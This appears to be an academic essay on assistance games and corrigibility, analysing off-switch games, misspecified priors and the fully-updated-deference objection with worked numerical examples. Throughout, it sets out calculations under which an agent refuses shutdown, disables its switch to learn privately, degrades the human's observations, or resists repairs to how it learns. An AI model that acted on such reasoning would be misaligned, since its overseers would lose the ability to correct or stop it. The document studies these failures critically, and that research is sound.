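The woman tells it to delete B, because that project is finished. If the assistant scores folders by a weighted sum of size and age, A or C always scores at least as well as B, whatever the weights. Milli and colleagues call an order *undominated* if some θ makes it best, and they show that a robot acting on an estimate of θ can follow only undominated orders. The assistant will therefore treat her sensible order as a mistake, even if it is the first she has ever given. With a third feature for finished projects, it could make sense of the order and follow it.

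In the simulations, maximum-likelihood robots whose models were missing features were less obedient than they should have been. Their autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models had extra features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, but they still earned a positive advantage and eventually reached the maximum because they could learn to ignore those features. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

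In the off-switch game, leaving out a preference can amount to giving it a probability of zero. Suppose that in every goal the assistant considers possible, the woman is glad to lose her old drafts. The assistant then sees no risk in deleting them, and if asking has any downside, it won't ask. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. If she objects, the assistant has to treat her objection as a mistake. If it is also learning how reliable she is, each objection will lower its estimate of her reliability and make it less likely to listen to the next.

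*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further away from her. The robot has a feature for its distance from the table but none for its distance from people. The push also changes its distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table, which isn't what she meant.

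Tracking uncertainty does not solve this problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a robot that tracks uncertainty tries to identify which of its hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. *The Veto Variable* cites researcher Ryan Carey's related warning that an agent with a wrong prior can resist correction even in an assistance game.

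Milli and colleagues use their result about first orders to propose a way for the robot to check whether it is missing features. The robot begins by obeying every order for a fixed number of rounds. For each order, it computes the maximum-likelihood θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If its features are adequate, and dominated orders are therefore rare, it should agree with nearly all of the orders. If it often disagrees, it probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

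The check can detect a missing feature only if that feature leads to orders the robot can't explain. The robot arm had an explanation for the push, though a bad one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* therefore has the robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain the person's actions, a measure called situational confidence, and use this to decide how much to learn from her. In an earlier user study with a robot arm, Bobu and colleagues found that a similar method reduced unintended learning.

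### Correcting all the beliefs together

An agent's silence is a failure of belief in the plain sense when the agent has the intended goal and would have asked if its probabilities had matched its evidence. This test requires correcting all of the agent's beliefs together, because the agent may have two errors that are each enough to keep it silent, and correcting only one would not make it ask.

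Suppose the evidence in the +10/−50 example supports a 10% chance of the bad outcome and a 10% chance that the human blocks a good action. The agent estimates these chances at 1% and 60%. Asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff, and the human always blocks bad actions.

| Beliefs corrected | Value of acting | Value of asking | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 3.96 | No |
| About the action only | 4 | 3.6 | No |
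| About the human only | 9.4 | 8.91 | No |
| Both | 4 | 8.1 | Yes |

This agent wanted the right thing all along and didn't ask only because its beliefs were wrong. A developer who corrected one of these beliefs and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the agent's motives were at fault.

The test is harder to apply when the agent's list of features leaves out something she cares about. If the agent can't explain six of the ten orders it has received, its evidence suggests that the list is incomplete. If its beliefs had matched that evidence, it would have doubted the list and deferred, so its mistaken beliefs explain why it didn't. But if every order so far fits the list, the agent may have drawn the right conclusions from its evidence, given the possibilities it started with. It is still wrong about what she wants, but no change in the probabilities it gives those possibilities would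 make it ask.

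## When an agent with the right goal and sound beliefs does not defer

The assistant that was reluctant to interrupt deleted the woman's drafts without asking, although it wanted what she wanted and had judged the odds correctly. Neither better evidence nor a better goal would have made it ask. An agent like this may not defer because the person answers badly, because asking is too burdensome, because there is still work to do after a shutdown order, or because it knows something the person doesn't.

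### The toddler in the self-driving car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not give an off switch to a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to preschool. Its driving may be faulty, but a toddler could hardly understand the problem or respond sensibly.

Suppose finishing the trip is worth +10 if the car is sound and −50 if it has a fault, and the car's test record supports a 0.1% chance of a fault. Driving on is then worth 9.94. If the toddler presses the switch half the time, for reasons unrelated to the driving, offering the switch is worth half as much, 4.97. Offering it to an adult who would notice any fault, and who stops a sound car once in a thousand trips, is worth about 9.98. The car should therefore give the adult a switch and keep it from the toddler. Its goal and its estimate of its driving are the same in both cases.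 The robot that Milli and colleagues studied overrules its owner's mistaken orders for a similar reason.

If the car crashes on one of the rare trips with a fault, an investigator who saw only the crash might wrongly conclude that the car had been overconfident.

An agent that refuses one person's orders won't necessarily refuse everyone's. For example, a self-driving car that ignores a toddler's orders can still obey a parent who is watching remotely.

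### The cost of asking

Answering questions takes time, even for a perfectly reliable human. If that time is worth c, the agent should ask only when the value of asking, Δ, is greater than c. The careful assistant saw a 1% chance of a loss of 50, so Δ was 0.5, and a question that took time worth 0.02 was well worth asking.

Now suppose the assistant moves folders to a recycle bin, so that she loses 1 from a mistake instead of 50. Δ falls to 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 she loses by being asked. Over a hundred such folders, she would lose 2 in total from the questions, compared with an expected loss of 1 if the assistant didn't ask. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that she will find at least one folder in the bin that she wanted to keep, but she is still better off, on average, with an assistant that doesn't ask.

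Current guidance for developers follows the same reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and it would relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. An action does less harm if it can be reversed, and a good record is evidence that harm is less likely. It also recommends reviewing actions in batches, so that one interruption covers many decisions.

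*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that can act or ask and a human who can trust or oversee. It includes a prompt that instructs a language-model agent to ask when the task is ambiguous, the action is risky or irreversible, or the agent is uncertain about the correct interpretation. Each of these conditions tends to raise Δ, but none concerns c. An agent that followed the prompt exactly would ask before every permanent deletion, no matter how sure it was or how busy its user was.

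An agent might not check in because asking takes human effort, but that doesn't explain why it would ignore an order to stop, since by then the human has already made the effort to decide.

### A shutdown order with work left to do

The original off-switch game ends after one round, so an agent that shuts down gives up only the action the human has just refused. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work on further reasons to avoid shutdown when the game lasts more than one round.

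Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, *a*, which is worth −1 to the human each time, and *b*, which is worth +1. The robot doesn't know either value. In the first round it proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that *a* would not help her, and in a one-round game it would switch itself off.

But 99 rounds remain, and her order was a response to *a*, so it is no evidence about *b*. If the robot stays idle for the rest of the round and proposes *b* in the next, she will approve, and they will earn 99 by the end. If *b* had been harmful, she would have refused it and they would have lost nothing. So staying on is better than shutting down if the robot thinks there is any chance that *b* is good. The robot respects her refusal of *a*, which makes it much less dangerous than one that goes ahead with *a* anyway, but it has disobeyed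 an order to shut down.

The problem arises because she has only one way to say no. Suppose she can also reply "wait", meaning that the robot should not do *a* but should stay on. If *b* is worth doing, a rational human who knows about it will say "wait". If she orders a shutdown instead, the robot can infer that *b* isn't worth doing either, so it no longer has a reason to stay on.

This repair is sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose the robot at first thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. She always orders a shutdown when *b* is bad, but one time in a hundred she also orders one by mistake when *b* is good, instead of saying "wait". After a shutdown order, the probability that *b* is good is 0.005/0.505, or about 1%. If she would judge *b* correctly once the robot proposed it, staying on is worth about 0.01 × 99, or nearly 1. With only one round left, it would be worth 0.01,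 and a slight disadvantage to staying on would be enough to make the robot comply. The longer the robot expects to be useful, the more reliable she has to be before it will treat her order as final.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, the human no longer knows everything the agent knows. Chance selects a state of the world, and each player makes an observation that may reveal only part of it. The agent has the same three moves as before, and the two players still share one payoff. Asking the human does not lower that payoff, and the human is perfectly rational.

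In their main example, a woman wants her assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

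| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she must decide from her version alone. She refuses on 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, while she still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. Their payoffs in the four cases are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

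The assistant skips the question about legacy code because her answer would be wrong whichever version she had. On 1.0 she would refuse code that works, and on 2.0 she would approve code that fails. Running legacy code without asking has an average payoff of 1, and asking first has an average payoff of −0.5, so Δ is −1.5. Yet she is rational, asking does not itself reduce the payoff, and the assistant correctly gives each version a 50% chance.

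If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two combinations that work, and the average payoff would rise to 2. In general, an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

Proposition 4.3 covers cases where one player's observations are redundant, meaning they add no information about the state to what the other player observes. If the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the agent always waits. If the human's are redundant, there is one in which the agent never waits. The player with redundant observations can't catch any mistake that the other would miss, so the other can safely decide alone. In the original off-switch game, the agent's observations are redundant.

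It might seem to follow that an agent will defer more as the human learns more, but this is false between the two extremes. Garber and colleagues describe a second version of the game with three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the woman sees only the first digit of her version number, the two do best when the assistant always asks and she approves only on 2.0. Their average payoff is then 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. She then refuses on 1.0 and approves on the other two versions, which raises the average to 4/3. If the assistant still asked about both types, the average would be 7/6.

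With the whole number, she can tell the system where type B code would do serious damage from the one where it would help. But this is useful only if she knows that the code is type B. She can infer this from the assistant's question if the assistant never asks about type A.

Reducing what the agent knows can also make it defer less, and so can letting it communicate more. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the agent send one additional message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. They leave open how often such cases arise outside their examples.

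In these games the players coordinate perfectly. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can happen when they don't and asking a question also lowers the payoff. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which its human operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth +430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She gives damage a 30% chance, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably topple.

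The robot shares her goal and knows more about the shelf than she does. If she took a question as a sign of danger and stopped the grasp, the robot would ask. It isn't sure how she weighs accidents against speed, but it thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the values above, so a question that she understood would be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. She and the robot could fix this by agreeing on what a question means. The failure also depends on the limited choices in Tong's game, where the robot can only go ahead or ask. In the off-switch game, it could have abandoned the grasp itself.

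### Should anyone accept a justified refusal?

Some defenders of assistance games accept that a well-specified assistant will sometimes refuse to switch off, and they see nothing wrong with this. Such an assistant includes the human's real goal among those it considers possible, and it interprets her behaviour correctly. It refuses only when its evidence suggests that refusing is better for her, as in the toddler example. They argue that insisting on obedience in those cases means preferring a result that is worse by her own standards. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to specify an assistant this exactly.

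Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate two properties a developer might want. An agent is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever the human should expect, from what she can observe, that shutdown would leave her better off. It can do this without taking orders from her. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it obeys every shutdown order, ensures that she gives the order whenever one is needed, and keeps its work in a state where shutting down does no harm on average. A shutdown-instructable agent does no harm on average, and neither does a shutdown-aligned agent that also keeps its work in such a state.

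An agent that knows what its user wants but disobeys her can fail her if her wishes change. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's decision about whether to end the conversation, then does the opposite of what she asks. Because it has worked out what she really wants, it still shuts down whenever it should. But if she came to care only about the chatbot obeying her, its behaviour would be worth −1 to her, and shutting it down would be worth 0. They prove that an agent that obeys her and keeps her vigilant is at least as good for her as shutdown, even if her preferences change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant. This guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that disobeys even occasionally.

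Critics of justified refusal object that, in practice, the overseer can't see whether the agent's beliefs are sound. An agent with a badly wrong prior may refuse just as confidently as one with an accurate prior, and offer equally plausible reasons. Suppose the overseer gains 10 from a refusal if the agent's beliefs are sound and loses 500 if they aren't. She should then accept the refusal only if she is more than 98% sure that they are sound.

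That is harder than finding that 98% of agents are sound, because faulty agents are likely to refuse more often. If 1% of agents are faulty and refuse half their shutdown orders, while the others refuse 1%, about a third of all refusals come from faulty agents. If she accepted all refusals, she would lose about 160 per refusal on average, even though 99% of the agents have exactly the right beliefs.

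An agent may also have reason to make its beliefs harder for the human to check. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that leaves the human with a less informative signal about the world. According to Garber and colleagues, that paper shows that private information can encourage interference even in an agent that shares the human's goal. They add that the payoff in these models may not capture everything she cares about, so a refusal to defer that maximises the payoff may still be bad for her.

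The two verdicts are compatible because the defenders are judging an agent whose beliefs are sound, while the critics are judging a rule for agents whose beliefs nobody has verified. The toddler's car has sound beliefs that engineers can check by measuring how often it crashes and how toddlers use buttons. It is much harder to collect such evidence for an assistant that claims to know its owner's long-term interests better than she does. The critics have the better case there, and some of them want agents to accept shutdown regardless of what the agents believe.

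### Restricting the second premise

Premise (2) of the argument from silence to error was that an agent with the right goal will defer if it is suitably uncertain about the human's preferences. The toddler's car and the file-deleting assistant both have the right goal and as much uncertainty as their evidence supports, and neither defers. For checking in, the premise should read:

2′. An agent with that goal will ask before acting if, on its evidence, the benefit of the human's answer outweighs the downside of asking.

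The value of her answer depends on how she would actually respond, given what she doesn't know and how she would interpret the question. Whether the agent accepts correction depends on a separate condition. It will obey a shutdown order if its evidence, including the order itself, suggests that shutting down is at least as good for her as anything else it could do in the time that remains.

Under (2′), when an agent with the right goal doesn't ask, we can conclude that its beliefs were at fault only if a question was worth the trouble on the evidence it had. A question was clearly worth the trouble for the agent that deleted PocketOS's production database and backups, because the possible harm was enormous and asking would have taken a minute. So if that agent had the right goal, its beliefs were very probably at fault. But when an assistant moves an old folder to the recycle bin without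 asking, that is no evidence of a false belief.

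## The fully updated deference objection

An agent with the right goal will obey a shutdown order if shutting down is at least as good for the human as anything else the agent could do. But one of its other options is to stay on and find out what she wants. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses this option to argue against relying on an agent's uncertainty about what humans want to make it defer.

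An agent's *target* is the utility function it is trying to serve. A *fully updated* agent has learned all it expects to learn about its target, so it gains nothing more from asking. According to the objection, such an agent has no reason left to defer, and an agent that expects to become fully updated may stop deferring long before it does.

### Why the agent seems to welcome shutdown

The objection starts from the concession that uncertainty can give an agent a reason to shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat what he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is a sign that continuing could end badly, so it changes what the agent expects to happen.

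Suppose a task is worth 10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. Carrying on is then worth about 9 on average. If people would ask the agent to stop in 90% of the catastrophic cases and 2% of the others, a request to stop raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Carrying on is now worth about −34, which is far worse than shutting down, worth 0.

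Arbital's example is an agent that considers three targets possible. The laptop example can be adapted to match, with invented numbers. The woman asks her assistant to sort a large archive of files, and it thinks she wants them sorted by project, by date or by correspondent, each with probability 1/3. Sorting the archive the way she wants is worth 1 to her, sorting it another way is worth 0, and a mixed scheme is worth 0.4 whichever order she wants. If the assistant shuts down, she will do the job herself. She knows which order she wants but will be less thorough, so the result is worth 0.6.

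| Option | She wants project | She wants date | She wants correspondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by project | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Use a mixed scheme | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shut down and leave it to her | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Shutting down is the best of these, even though the assistant is the better archivist. If it knew the right order, it could achieve 1 where she achieves 0.6, but of the two, only she knows the order.

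In Arbital's version, the agent has already begun to pursue one target when its programmers move towards the shutdown button. Suppose the assistant is sorting by project when the woman reaches for the switch. It concludes that she doesn't want that order, which leaves a 50% chance that she wants date and a 50% chance that she wants correspondent. Sorting by either one is now worth 0.5, and a scheme that mixes the two might be worth 0.55. She can still achieve 0.6, so the assistant lets her switch it off.

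For this to work, the humans must tend to pursue whichever target is correct, and the possible targets must differ so much that no compromise serves them all well. Arbital describes an agent that thinks its target is either paperclips or staples. Filling half the universe with each would probably score higher on average than anything humans would do, so the agent would not shut down. A wider range of targets usually makes compromise less attractive. With a hundred equally likely ways to sort the archive, a guess would be worth 0.01, and the woman would still get 0.6 by doing it herself.

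### Staying on to learn

The assistant could also refuse to shut down, watch which files she opens and how she looks for them, and sort the archive once it knows what she wants. If the delay lowers the value of the result by 0.05, this option is worth 0.95 whichever order she has in mind, compared with 0.6 for shutting down.

It might fail to learn the answer and have to fall back on the mixed scheme. If learning succeeds with probability q, staying on is worth 0.95q + 0.4(1 − q). This exceeds 0.6 once q is above 0.2/0.55, or about 36%. In general, if the humans would achieve h, a compromise m and a successful learner ℓ, the agent prefers to stay on when

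q > (h − m) / (ℓ − m).

An order to stop can lower this threshold, because the assistant learns part of what it needed to know from the order and so needs the woman's guidance less. When she reaches for the switch and thereby rules out sorting by project, the value of the compromise rises from 0.4 to 0.55, and the assistant prefers to stay on once q exceeds 12.5%.

The threshold rises if she has good plans for after the shutdown. Suppose she would replace the assistant with a corrected version and end up with an archive worth 0.9. If all three orders are possible, as they were at the start, the assistant would then need a q of about 91%.

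The assistant can be very attentive to her throughout, studying her habits and asking her dozens of questions. But it does this to get information, and it can get that without letting her decide whether it stays on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn at the end of the off-switch paper that an agent with other sources of information might have a reason to disable its switch, learn what it can, and only then decide whether to act.

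In the one-round game, other information can't improve on deferring to a human who never errs. In the +10/−50 example, asking her is worth 9, which is all that an agent with perfect knowledge could get. If she wrongly blocks one good action in five, asking is worth 7.2. That is still well above the 4 from acting at once, so in the original game the agent defers. But if the agent can also run a private test that reveals whether the action is good and lowers the payoff by 0.5, then disabling the switch, running the test and acting on the result is worth 8.5. The agent therefore no longer defers, even though it is as uncertain before the test as it was in the original game.

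Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left multi-step games to future work, and in 2025 Benavoli and colleagues did the same for repeated exchanges in their signalling game. Neither group's theorems therefore cover an assistant that can keep learning from its owner after she has told it to stop.

### Acting now on what it will learn later

The assistant has a reason to refuse to be switched off even before it has finished learning. On the first day, it gives each order one chance in three. It doesn't know yet which one it will settle on, but it can predict that in all three cases it will prefer doing the job itself, worth 0.95, to leaving it to her, worth 0.6. It can do the job only if it is still running, so it already has a reason to refuse if she tries to switch it off that day.

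Arbital supports this by pointing out that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its opinion to move in a particular direction, because it would already have made any move it foresaw. If people can predict that an agent will want to act without interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently capable agent can predict this too, and will behave from the start much as it would at the end. Arbital suggests that human-level reasoning would be enough to make this prediction, and perhaps less. The agent can make it without any idea which target is correct, because the prediction is about who should do the job.

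If Arbital is right, the exception *The Veto Variable* makes for uncertain agents does not cover an agent that expects to settle the question on its own.

Foresight matters less if resistance is likely to fail. Suppose the assistant's attempt to stay on works half the time, and the woman switches it off the other half. If a failed attempt does no damage, trying is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775, so the assistant still tries. If a failed attempt damages the archive so badly that she achieves only 0.2, trying is worth 0.575, which is less than the 0.6 from complying, so the assistant complies.

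The agent also doesn't have to expect to become certain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reproduces an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Yudkowsky argues that the agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she wants her files sorted by date, and another month of watching would raise this to 92% but lower the value of the result by 0.05. It will stop watching and sort by date, for an expected value of 0.9. It is fully updated in the sense that matters here, although it still has a 10% chance of being wrong. With these payoffs, any confidence above 60% makes sorting the archive better than leaving it to her.

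### Asking permission to keep learning

Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action the human may have reasons to forbid. The agent might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes. Unless the agent is certain that observing is harmless, it should announce that it wants to continue and let the human decide, just as it would with any other action in the off-switch game.

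The archive numbers support his claim if she can tell whether the assistant's learning would succeed. She then lets the assistant continue when its learning would succeed and switches it off otherwise.

| Policy | Learning would succeed | Learning would fail | Average if q = 50% | Average if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay on whatever she decides | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.675 | 0.895 |
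| Propose to stay on and let her decide | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.915 |

Letting her decide is best for every q between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he claims in the exchange that accepting shutdown is never the best course for such an agent. An agent that could learn more still has reason to defer, as long as her decision is evidence of what it would learn.

But she may be wrong about that. When q is 50%, the assistant should still let her decide unless it expects her to refuse more than 57% of the learning that would succeed. When q is 90%, it stops letting her decide once it expects her to refuse more than about 6%. An agent that is confident in its own learning will therefore defer only if it expects the human to make few mistakes. Her decision is also harder than before because, although she knows how she wants her files sorted, she now has to judge whether a machine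 will work that out correctly from watching her.

Russell's reply also gives the agent no reason to defer after it has finished learning. By then it has no reason to propose more observation, and if it thinks she makes any mistakes about sorting, it will expect to do better by acting without her approval.

### Two ways to keep the agent uncertain

If learning ends deference, developers might try to prevent the learning. One option discussed on Arbital is to make human behaviour uninformative, so that the agent could watch people without learning which target is correct.

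But the assistant was willing to shut down only because it expected the woman to sort her files in the right order afterwards. If she does, her behaviour depends on the right order, so an assistant that watches her can work out what that order is. If the way she handled her files had no connection with the right order, she would hit on it by luck one time in three, and leaving the job to her would be worth a third of 0.6, or 0.2. The assistant would then use its mixed scheme, which is worth 0.4, rather than shut down.

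The assistant would also learn nothing from her behaviour if she did the same thing whichever order was right, for instance by using a mixed scheme of her own. But the assistant could copy her scheme and, as the better archivist, probably improve on it.

Keeping the utility function secret comes closest to avoiding this problem. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who writes down his utility function, locks it in a safe deposit box and tells an AI to maximise whatever is written there. If the AI can't get at the paper and expects people to follow what he wrote after the shutdown, q is low and the AI has a reason to shut down. But it also has a reason to look for a way into the box, and the owner's behaviour gives it clues every day unless that behaviour is unrelated to what he wrote.

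Developers could instead make the uncertainty permanent. Suppose the right order for the archive depends on the roll of a die that someone destroyed before anyone looked at it. The assistant could never learn which order is right, but the woman doesn't know either. If she picked one, she would again achieve only 0.2 on average, so the assistant would have no reason to shut down for her sake.

It would use the mixed scheme, and nothing it could observe would change its mind. Like any agent that has run out of useful evidence, it acts on the average of the targets it still considers possible, which Arbital writes as the constant utility function

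Σ P(i) · U_i,

where U_i is one of the possible targets and P(i) is the probability that the agent gives it after learning all it can. An assistant that will be unsure forever can therefore resist shutdown as firmly as one that was built to prefer mixed schemes.

Uncertainty makes an agent accept shutdown only if the humans know something it doesn't and it can't benefit from their knowledge more easily by staying on. Both proposals keep the agent ignorant by removing the connection between what people do and what the agent is trying to achieve, but that connection was its reason to defer.

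### Can an agent expect its own learning to fail?

Developers who try to shut the agent down may think that it would go wrong even after learning all it could. If the agent agreed, it would put q near zero and shut down. According to Arbital, developers would like the agent to have this belief, but it is hard to see how to produce it. Ordinarily, an agent that learns of a flaw in its reasoning corrects for it and then trusts the corrected reasoning. To shut down, the agent would have to believe that its conclusions about its target will still be wrong after every such correction, and that this undermines every decision except shutting down.

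Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people's choices very well, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. He can't escape by taking the warning into account, because Death has already allowed for that. Arbital offers the resemblance as a lead for research and doubts that any existing decision theory supplies the reasoning an agent would need.

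A more ordinary kind of doubt might make the assistant accept shutdown for a while. If only 30% of similar assistants had ended up sorting their owners' files correctly, this assistant could take 30% as its own q, which is below the threshold of 36%, and shut down. But if it expected that studying the failures would raise its chance of success to 50%, it would again prefer to stay on.

The agent would likewise resist repairs to the way it learns. Suppose the assistant infers what the woman wants from the files she opens most often, and its developers want it to rely on what she tells it instead. The assistant judges the change by the target its present method would lead to. If it expects the new method to lead to a different target, it has the same reason to prevent the change as a machine with a fixed goal has to prevent people from changing that goal.

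### The effect on the argument from silence to error

By premise (2) of that argument, an agent with the right goal will defer if it is suitably uncertain. The assistant gives each way of sorting the archive a probability of 1/3, which may be exactly what its evidence supports, but it can still refuse to shut down. So when deferring means accepting correction, the premise can fail even if the agent is as uncertain as it can be.

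The assistant may also keep checking in during this time. Questions are a good way to learn, so an agent that intends to refuse shutdown might ask more of them than an agent that would comply. It stops asking only when it no longer expects the answers to help.

The narrower condition for shutdown orders still holds. But an agent that shuts down gives up whatever it might have learned in the time that remains, so one that learns quickly and expects a long future will rarely judge shutting down to be the best option.

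The agent's refusal to defer also doesn't show that its beliefs are mistaken. It could check each of its probabilities against its evidence, find no error, and still resist. More evidence usually corrects a false belief, but here it would bring the agent closer to having no use for the human's decision.

The figure of 0.95 is the assistant's own estimate of how well it will do by the target it expects to identify, which may not be what the woman wants. If it is, she gets a better archive than she could have made herself, and switching the assistant off would have been a mistake. But the same calculation would lead the assistant to refuse her even if the target were wrong, and she might then be unable to find her files.

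## Whether a wrong prior is a belief or a motive

Suppose the woman wants her archive sorted by project. If the assistant that resisted shutdown considered that order possible and reads her behaviour correctly, it will learn her preference given enough evidence. It then stops asking because it knows the answer, and it sorts the archive as she wanted. In *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, an online discussion of when doubt makes an agent cautious, one commenter calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible" and finds that acceptable. The agent doesn't have to learn everything, either. The same discussion gives the example of a household robot that never works out the best cleaning schedule, which is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly. An agent like this doesn't defer, but nothing has gone wrong with its beliefs or motives.

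If the assistant never considered sorting by project, or if it misreads the woman's behaviour, it can become confident of the wrong order, and more evidence may then make things worse. Suppose it starts out undecided between project and date. It assumes someone who wants date order opens their newest file 80% of the time, and someone who wants project order does so 50% of the time. She wants project order, but she has a deadline, so 70% of the files she opens are her newest.

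| Files opened so far | Probability it gives to date order | The same, if it had assumed 70% for project order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 36% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 6% |

One wrong number about how people behave has made the assistant almost certain of the wrong order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar result, but also shows that, under some further assumptions, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. In its experiments with several human biases, the error in the inferred preferences shrank as the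 model improved. So the assistant would benefit from a better model of the woman, but not from reading another hundred files with the same model.

### An agent that is unsure only about the colour

Scott Alexander gives a more extreme example on Astral Codex Ten. Some people try to build an AI that pursues human preferences and partly succeed. The AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. When its makers try to shut it down, they argue that it may get the colour wrong if it carries on, but that if it lets them stop it, they will build a world with plenty of the right colour. The AI asks them what their favourite colour is. They say red, so it kills them and makes red paperclips.

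This AI is really uncertain, asks people questions because it wants to know, and believes their answers. But every possibility it considers is a universe full of paperclips, so nothing they tell it could lead it to anything else.

Russell objected that an AI could end up like this only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. He added that a smaller error might not matter much. If the prior leaves out people's true preferences but includes a close substitute, and pursuing the substitute gives them at least 99.9% of what they would otherwise have got, they are probably still far better off than without help. Alexander argues that the AI would resist shutdown even if its idea of human preferences were only 0.1% off. Both could be right, since an AI that resists shutdown may still do people a great deal of good.

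But a small error about preferences can have large results. Suppose an assistant clearing a full disk judges 999 of the woman's 1,000 folders correctly but deletes the one she cares about most, which holds the only copy of her photographs. It is right about 99.9% of the folders. Russell's 99.9% instead measures what people end up with, so it already excludes mistakes of this kind.

Yudkowsky expects such mistakes from every learning rule anyone can currently state. In his view, by the time the agent stopped finding evidence worth collecting, its average over the remaining candidates would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this in the exchange. Alexander concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

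### A robot with a sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error of this kind can make an off switch ineffective. A robot can take a safe action, which is worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. She recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow her recommendation. It assumes that she recommends the better action more than 99% of the time.

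There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a plus sign where the minus sign should be. A faulty robot thinks *a* is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it takes *a* whatever she recommends. In half of these cases θ is 1 and she loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value for her. She can't get more than 2 in the other 95% of cases, which contribute at most 1.9, so the total is negative whatever she does.

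Carey then lets her order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has set out on *a* but before any harm occurs. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and so ignores the order. If its programmers hard-code it to obey shutdown orders, she can recommend the safe action and then shut the robot down if it ignores the recommendation. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9, as long as the robot can't avoid the point where she can stop it.

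The faulty robot starts with the correct probabilities for θ, but her advice can't improve them. The robot calculates that *a* is better for either value of θ, so if she recommends the safe action, it treats this as a mistake, which is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1.

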